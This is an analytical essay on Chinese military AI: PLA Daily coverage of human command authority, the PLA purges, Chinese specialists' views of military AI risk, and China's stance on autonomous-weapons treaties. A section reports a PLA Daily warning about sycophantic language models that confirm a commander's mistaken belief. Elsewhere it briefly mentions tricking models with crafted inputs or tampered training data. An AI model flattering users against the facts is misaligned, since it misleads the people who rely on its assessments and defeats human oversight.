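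Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often the newspaper repeats the line. Lim selected about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026, then searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. Lim counted an article as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it.

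| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold | 15% |
| Affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold | 19% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | | |

Affirmations of human authority grew faster than AI coverage as a whole, so enthusiasm for AI has not displaced them. However, many articles about AI have nothing to do with command. By Lim's count, articles that link the two roughly tripled, only slightly less than the 3.4-fold increase in affirmations. When the newspaper discusses AI in command, it seems to affirm human authority about as regularly as it did in 2018.

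Keyword counts can show that a phrase is common and has stayed common. Because *PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, they also show what the institution is willing to print under its name. But an article that argues a point at length counts the same as one that repeats a stock phrase, and the method may miss a writer who makes the point in unusual words. The counts also don't show what officers privately believe or how much autonomy a deployed system has. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 of the newspaper's articles and found that their writers expected large advantages from AI while acknowledging malfunctions and biased data.

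### The purge of experienced commanders

Lim mainly argues that Xi is removing the people the official line depends on. On January 24, 2026, the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. In September the Politburo expelled both from the Party. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

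The losses go well beyond the commission. By February 2026, Lin and colleagues at CSIS had counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 missing or possibly purged. Of 52 key leadership posts, 11 had a permanent holder, 23 had an acting one, 12 appeared vacant and the status of six was unknown. Among the purged or possibly purged officers still on active duty, 61 percent came from the operational side of the PLA rather than its political side. The Joint Staff Department, which plans joint operations, lost its chief and four deputies.

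Lim believes that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for what the purges have removed, although *PLA Daily* insists that machines cannot replace commanders. But the purges do not contradict the newspaper's position as worded, because the articles Lim counted reserve authority and responsibility for a human commander, and a newly promoted general can hold both. The purges make that position less useful in practice, however, because an inexperienced commander is less likely to notice when the software's proposal is wrong.

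The PLA has also kept functioning. Lin and colleagues found that Chinese military activity around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan increased overall in 2025, while acting officers held many of the posts. Larger operations show signs of damage. In 2024 the PLA began major exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them; in 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and those involving more than one service fell from four to none. With only two large Taiwan exercises a year, the delays could have other causes. But the December exercise followed the appointment of a new eastern commander and looked more like those of 2024, which suggests that the PLA recovers at least partly once it fills a post.

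China has since filled more of its senior military posts. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that insignia and seating at a November meeting in Beijing revealed more of the new regional commanders. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) described continuing weapons tests and increasingly complex exercises, but quoted the analyst Ruby Osman's doubts about the most demanding operations, such as a full-scale war over Taiwan.

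The commission itself is the exception. Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill it at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but left him and Xi as the commission's only members. This supports Lim's view that Xi is willing to tolerate the vacancies.

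### Whether the purges explain the interest in AI

The dates count against the idea that the purges simply caused the PLA's interest in AI decision support. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, six years before the current round of purges. The PLA notices that CSET examined date from 2023 and 2024, when the authorities officially purged 19 senior officers. The PLA cannot have issued them to replace the commanders it lost later. The authorities purged another 15 officers in 2025, when at least 46 more went missing, and the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu came after that.

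Each development can also be explained on its own. Wang and colleagues connect the PLA's interest in AI with its goal of matching or exceeding American military power by mid-century. Armed forces that have had no such purge are buying similar systems. The purges began with corruption, especially in the Rocket Force's purchasing, and observers also suspect factional struggles and doubts about loyalty. Distrust of officers' competence may still have contributed to both developments, since complaints about PLA commanders predate them.

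Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to hide failures, so their reports may make units look readier than they are. If ten battalions each report 90 percent of full strength but have only 60 percent, a planning system will count the equivalent of nine full battalions instead of six and approve a plan that needs eight. Lim applies this argument only to systems that use human reports, so it has little bearing on software that tracks submarines by sonar.

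The commission evidently worries about false reports, because its disciplinary rules from late 2025 condemn "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to matters such as data quality, and the term for data fabrication appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that connected political pressure on officers with the data that military AI would use. Writers may not have seen the connection, or they may be unable to criticize Xi's campaign in the commission's own newspaper.

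There is no public case of a PLA system giving bad advice because of false reports, which would also mislead a human staff. Software adds to the danger because its output looks exact. A staff officer who knows the battalions might doubt a reported figure of 90 percent, but that knowledge will not be in the planning system unless someone has dared to record it.

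## Chinese military scholars on AI risk and arms control

Chinese officers and engineers have described many ways besides false reports that military software can go wrong. Most of their articles appear in specialist journals that few foreigners read. Chinese officials tell the United Nations that people must always control weapons. Foreign analysts disagree about whether they mean it, and the articles bear on that dispute.

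### Journal articles from 2020 to 2022

The fullest study of this literature is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), from CSET. Bresnick searched China's main academic database for articles published from 2020 to 2022, pairing "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Bresnick read 130 relevant articles in full and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from elsewhere or gave no affiliation. The most common affiliation is the National University of Defense Technology. The Academy of Military Science is not among the top seven, so the study is a better guide to Chinese defense specialists in general than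 to the academy.

People cannot easily tell from a neural network's parameters why it produced a given output. Several authors expect commanders to distrust advice that comes without reasons, and some consider this lack of explainability especially dangerous in nuclear command and early warning. Others worry about automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output too readily.

Some scholars want restrictions on military AI because people may not be able to control it fully. They also note that an enemy can trick a model with inputs designed to cause errors, or tamper with its training data. Some argue that AI cannot tell combatants from civilians.

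The PLA has few combat records, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a model trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Even records from a real battle would be hard to use, because deception and confusion make it difficult to label what a sensor detected. The authors recommend using methods that learn from few examples, combining data with human knowledge, and getting help from commercial firms.

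No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may meet. Ten conditions, such as weather, terrain and jamming, with four possible values each would already produce more than a million combinations (4¹⁰). Chinese authors also complain of high costs and a lack of standards. Several want developers to test each component separately and then within the larger system, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

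Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick cites think that emerging technologies could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or build up their arsenals. A biased algorithm could raise a false alarm, and a cyberattack could spread faster than leaders can respond. Some experts fear attacks on nuclear command systems. According to CSET's summary, Bresnick wrote in a later Lawfare article that many of these experts feared uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

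Despite these fears, the scholars generally appear to favour building the weapons. Most believe the United States is ahead, and many hope AI will help China overtake it.

Bresnick's method probably makes Chinese specialists look more worried than they are. Search terms such as "strategic stability" favour articles about danger, and the 59 articles were chosen because they discuss obstacles. Because openly criticizing the PLA can harm a career, Bresnick reasonably counted recommendations as evidence of weakness too, but an engineer who asks for better sensors may just want a larger budget. Censorship may have had the opposite effect by removing the harshest criticism. Bresnick adds that even PLA authors may not know about the newest systems, and does not claim that any of these authors influence policy.

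Nearly all of the articles predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and their claim that AI cannot reason or handle abstract concepts is out of date. Their complaints about combat data and testing are less dated, because more capable models do not make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

### Models that flatter their users

Language models have added a problem, AI "sycophancy", that Bresnick's account of the older articles does not include. On June 9, 2026, *PLA Daily* warned of this tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. The newspaper blamed training methods and user feedback, according to *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers and then train it to produce answers that score well. If people rate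 agreement highly, the model learns to agree.

The article said such a model could distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and warned of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

This is a problem for the official position on human command, which relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a commander wrongly believes that an enemy brigade is retreating and asks the software to assess the evidence. A sycophantic model will agree, and the commander will take its answer as independent confirmation. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't help much if the machine repeats that person's error. The article is not doctrine, but it discussed the PLA's own use of AI for a PLA audience.

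### What the academy's scholars have said

The academy's scholars have said much less in public about AI risk, and mostly to foreign audiences. Two of the clearest statements come from the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing. The China Association for Military Science, a body with close ties to the academy, started the forum in 2006.

Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who directed the academy's center on US-China defense relations, said at the Xiangshan Forum in 2019 that replacing soldiers with machines could prevent casualties but "also makes war easier" (Huang, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*). Most of the fears in Bresnick's articles are about systems failing. Yao's concern would remain even if better testing made the machines work perfectly, because a government that expects few of its own soldiers to die has less reason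 to avoid a war.

At the forum in September 2025, You Guangrong, a research fellow at the academy, called for countries to govern AI together and observed that unmanned and AI-powered equipment blurs the line between military and civilian uses (Li, 2025, *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*). You Guangrong also wanted countries to stay open to technological development rather than "seek isolation". This last point is close to the government's complaint about foreign restrictions on technology, so the speech is little evidence of what academy researchers think independently.

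The academy also sent representatives to a seminar on military AI at Tsinghua University on July 1, 2026. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026) lists the academy among the participants but does not attribute any opinions to its representatives. The participants discussed confidence-building measures, legal reviews of new weapons and the meaning of human control.

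Zhou Bo, who moderated one of the sessions, is a retired PLA senior colonel and a fellow at CISS, not an academy scholar. Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'* describes another Tsinghua event in mid-2026, where Zhou argued that China and the United States should lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested there that the two countries discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define.

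### The government's position

China has addressed autonomous weapons mainly in talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a 2018 paper for those talks, it listed five features of the weapons it wanted to discuss, and it used the list again in 2022.

China released a broader position paper on military AI in December 2021. When presenting it in Geneva, Ambassador Li Song asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, point out that the position paper calls for responsible development without defining it. They thought China unlikely to propose any limit on developing military AI because it was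 adding AI to its own forces so quickly.

China's support for a treaty is conditional. In October 2025 it told a UN General Assembly committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) adds that countries should first agree on what the weapons are and which of them to regulate. In June 2026 the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated that weapons should stay under human control at all times. But he also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to a summary by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

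The defense ministry has been blunter. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes his warning against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and a comparison with the film *The Terminator*. He also repeated Li's 2021 objection to absolute military dominance almost word for word.

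China has agreed on general principles with the United States. Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This does not rule out other uses of AI in nuclear forces. Su and Yuan quote Chinese authors who list possible uses, including better intelligence analysis, improved command systems and more autonomous launchers. Their list is not evidence that China has adopted any of these uses.

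Xi's meeting with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems to have produced a wider understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean approving every strike or merely switching the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

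### The five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

Under China's 2022 working paper, countries would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by Tsinghua scholars, restates the paper's five features of an unacceptable weapon. The table applies them to an imaginary drone that selects and attacks its own targets but has an off switch, and to an ordinary anti-personnel landmine.

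| Feature | Meaning | Drone with an off switch | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough force to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole mission | Disputable | Yes |
| Irreversibility | No means of stopping it once activated | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it can recognize military targets | Yes |
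| Evolution | Learns and extends its functions beyond what people predicted | No, if its software is fixed | No |

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues that China would prohibit a weapon only if it had all five features at once. The wording of China's paper supports this, since a weapon must have at least these five to count as unacceptable. The drone would therefore not be banned, and even the landmine falls outside the definition, because it does not learn. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, since it could attack their own troops and they could not stop it.

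To qualify as acceptable under China's requirements, the drone would still have to stay under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An off switch may formally meet the requirement for human intervention but fail in use. If one operator supervises 40 drones and each selects a target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds to check each attack. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator has no control at all. Chinese experts cited in Bresnick's study describe how jamming cuts drones off from their operators, and some recommend more autonomy as the remedy.

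The Tsinghua glossary also contains a much stricter standard. It interprets "meaningful human control" as human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before striking. The imaginary drone would clearly fail this standard. But the glossary says that the phrase is not an official military term, and its scholars do not speak for the government.

The best defense of China's definition is that the major military powers might accept a narrow ban, while regulation could cover everything outside it. That works only if countries agree on the regulations.

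### The Geneva talks of November 2026

In November 2025, 156 countries in the UN committee backed a resolution urging progress toward rules on AI weapons. Russia and the United States opposed it, and China abstained. A new resolution in October 2026 called for negotiations and received 163 votes, with five against and nine abstentions. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China did not vote against the resolution, though it may have abstained again.

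The convention's members met in Geneva the following month. Because they decide by consensus, any of the 128 parties can block a proposal. Most wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty weakened the text through the final night to satisfy Russia and the United States. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate", and at about 3:30 in the morning "elaborate" replaced it. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed.

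On November 21 the members agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The *Guardian* counted China among the countries that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). That position went somewhat further than China's abstention a year earlier. However, because Russia refused, China never had to accept a particular limit.

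### Whether China means it

The strongest evidence that the concern is real is the intended audience. The 59 articles in Bresnick's study were written in Chinese for other specialists, and more than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. The writers had little reason to invent problems for foreign readers, and some professional reason to keep quiet. Their complaints are also specific, down to paper records and missing test standards. *PLA Daily* also addressed its warning about flattering AI models to the PLA's own forces. An army has selfish reasons to fear a weapon that could hit its own troops or start a war by mistake.

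But someone can fear unreliable weapons without supporting arms control. An engineer who distrusts a targeting system may want more money to improve it, and most of the remedies in Bresnick's study are of this kind. Yao's worry that AI makes war easier is a better argument for restraint, but far fewer Chinese military authors seem to have made it in public.

Sceptics think China's diplomacy aims to restrain the United States while China builds its own weapons. They can point to China's repeated attacks on "absolute military superiority", which are plainly about the United States, and to a definition that would ban almost nothing the PLA might want. China also says a treaty should wait until the time is right, which lets it endorse one without saying when. Meanwhile, the PLA is asking companies for targeting tools and drone-control systems. Mako adds that China reveals very little about its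 legal reviews of new weapons, though other major powers are similarly secretive.

None of this proves bad faith. A country that believes it is behind has reason to want limits on the leader, and it may keep building weapons in case none are agreed. Russia and the United States also did more than China to weaken the Geneva text. Still, the sceptics explain China's treaty position better, because China has not publicly offered to give up any weapon it is likely to want. The journals are good evidence that Chinese specialists worry about military AI, but no public evidence connects those worries to the instructions Chinese diplomats receive.
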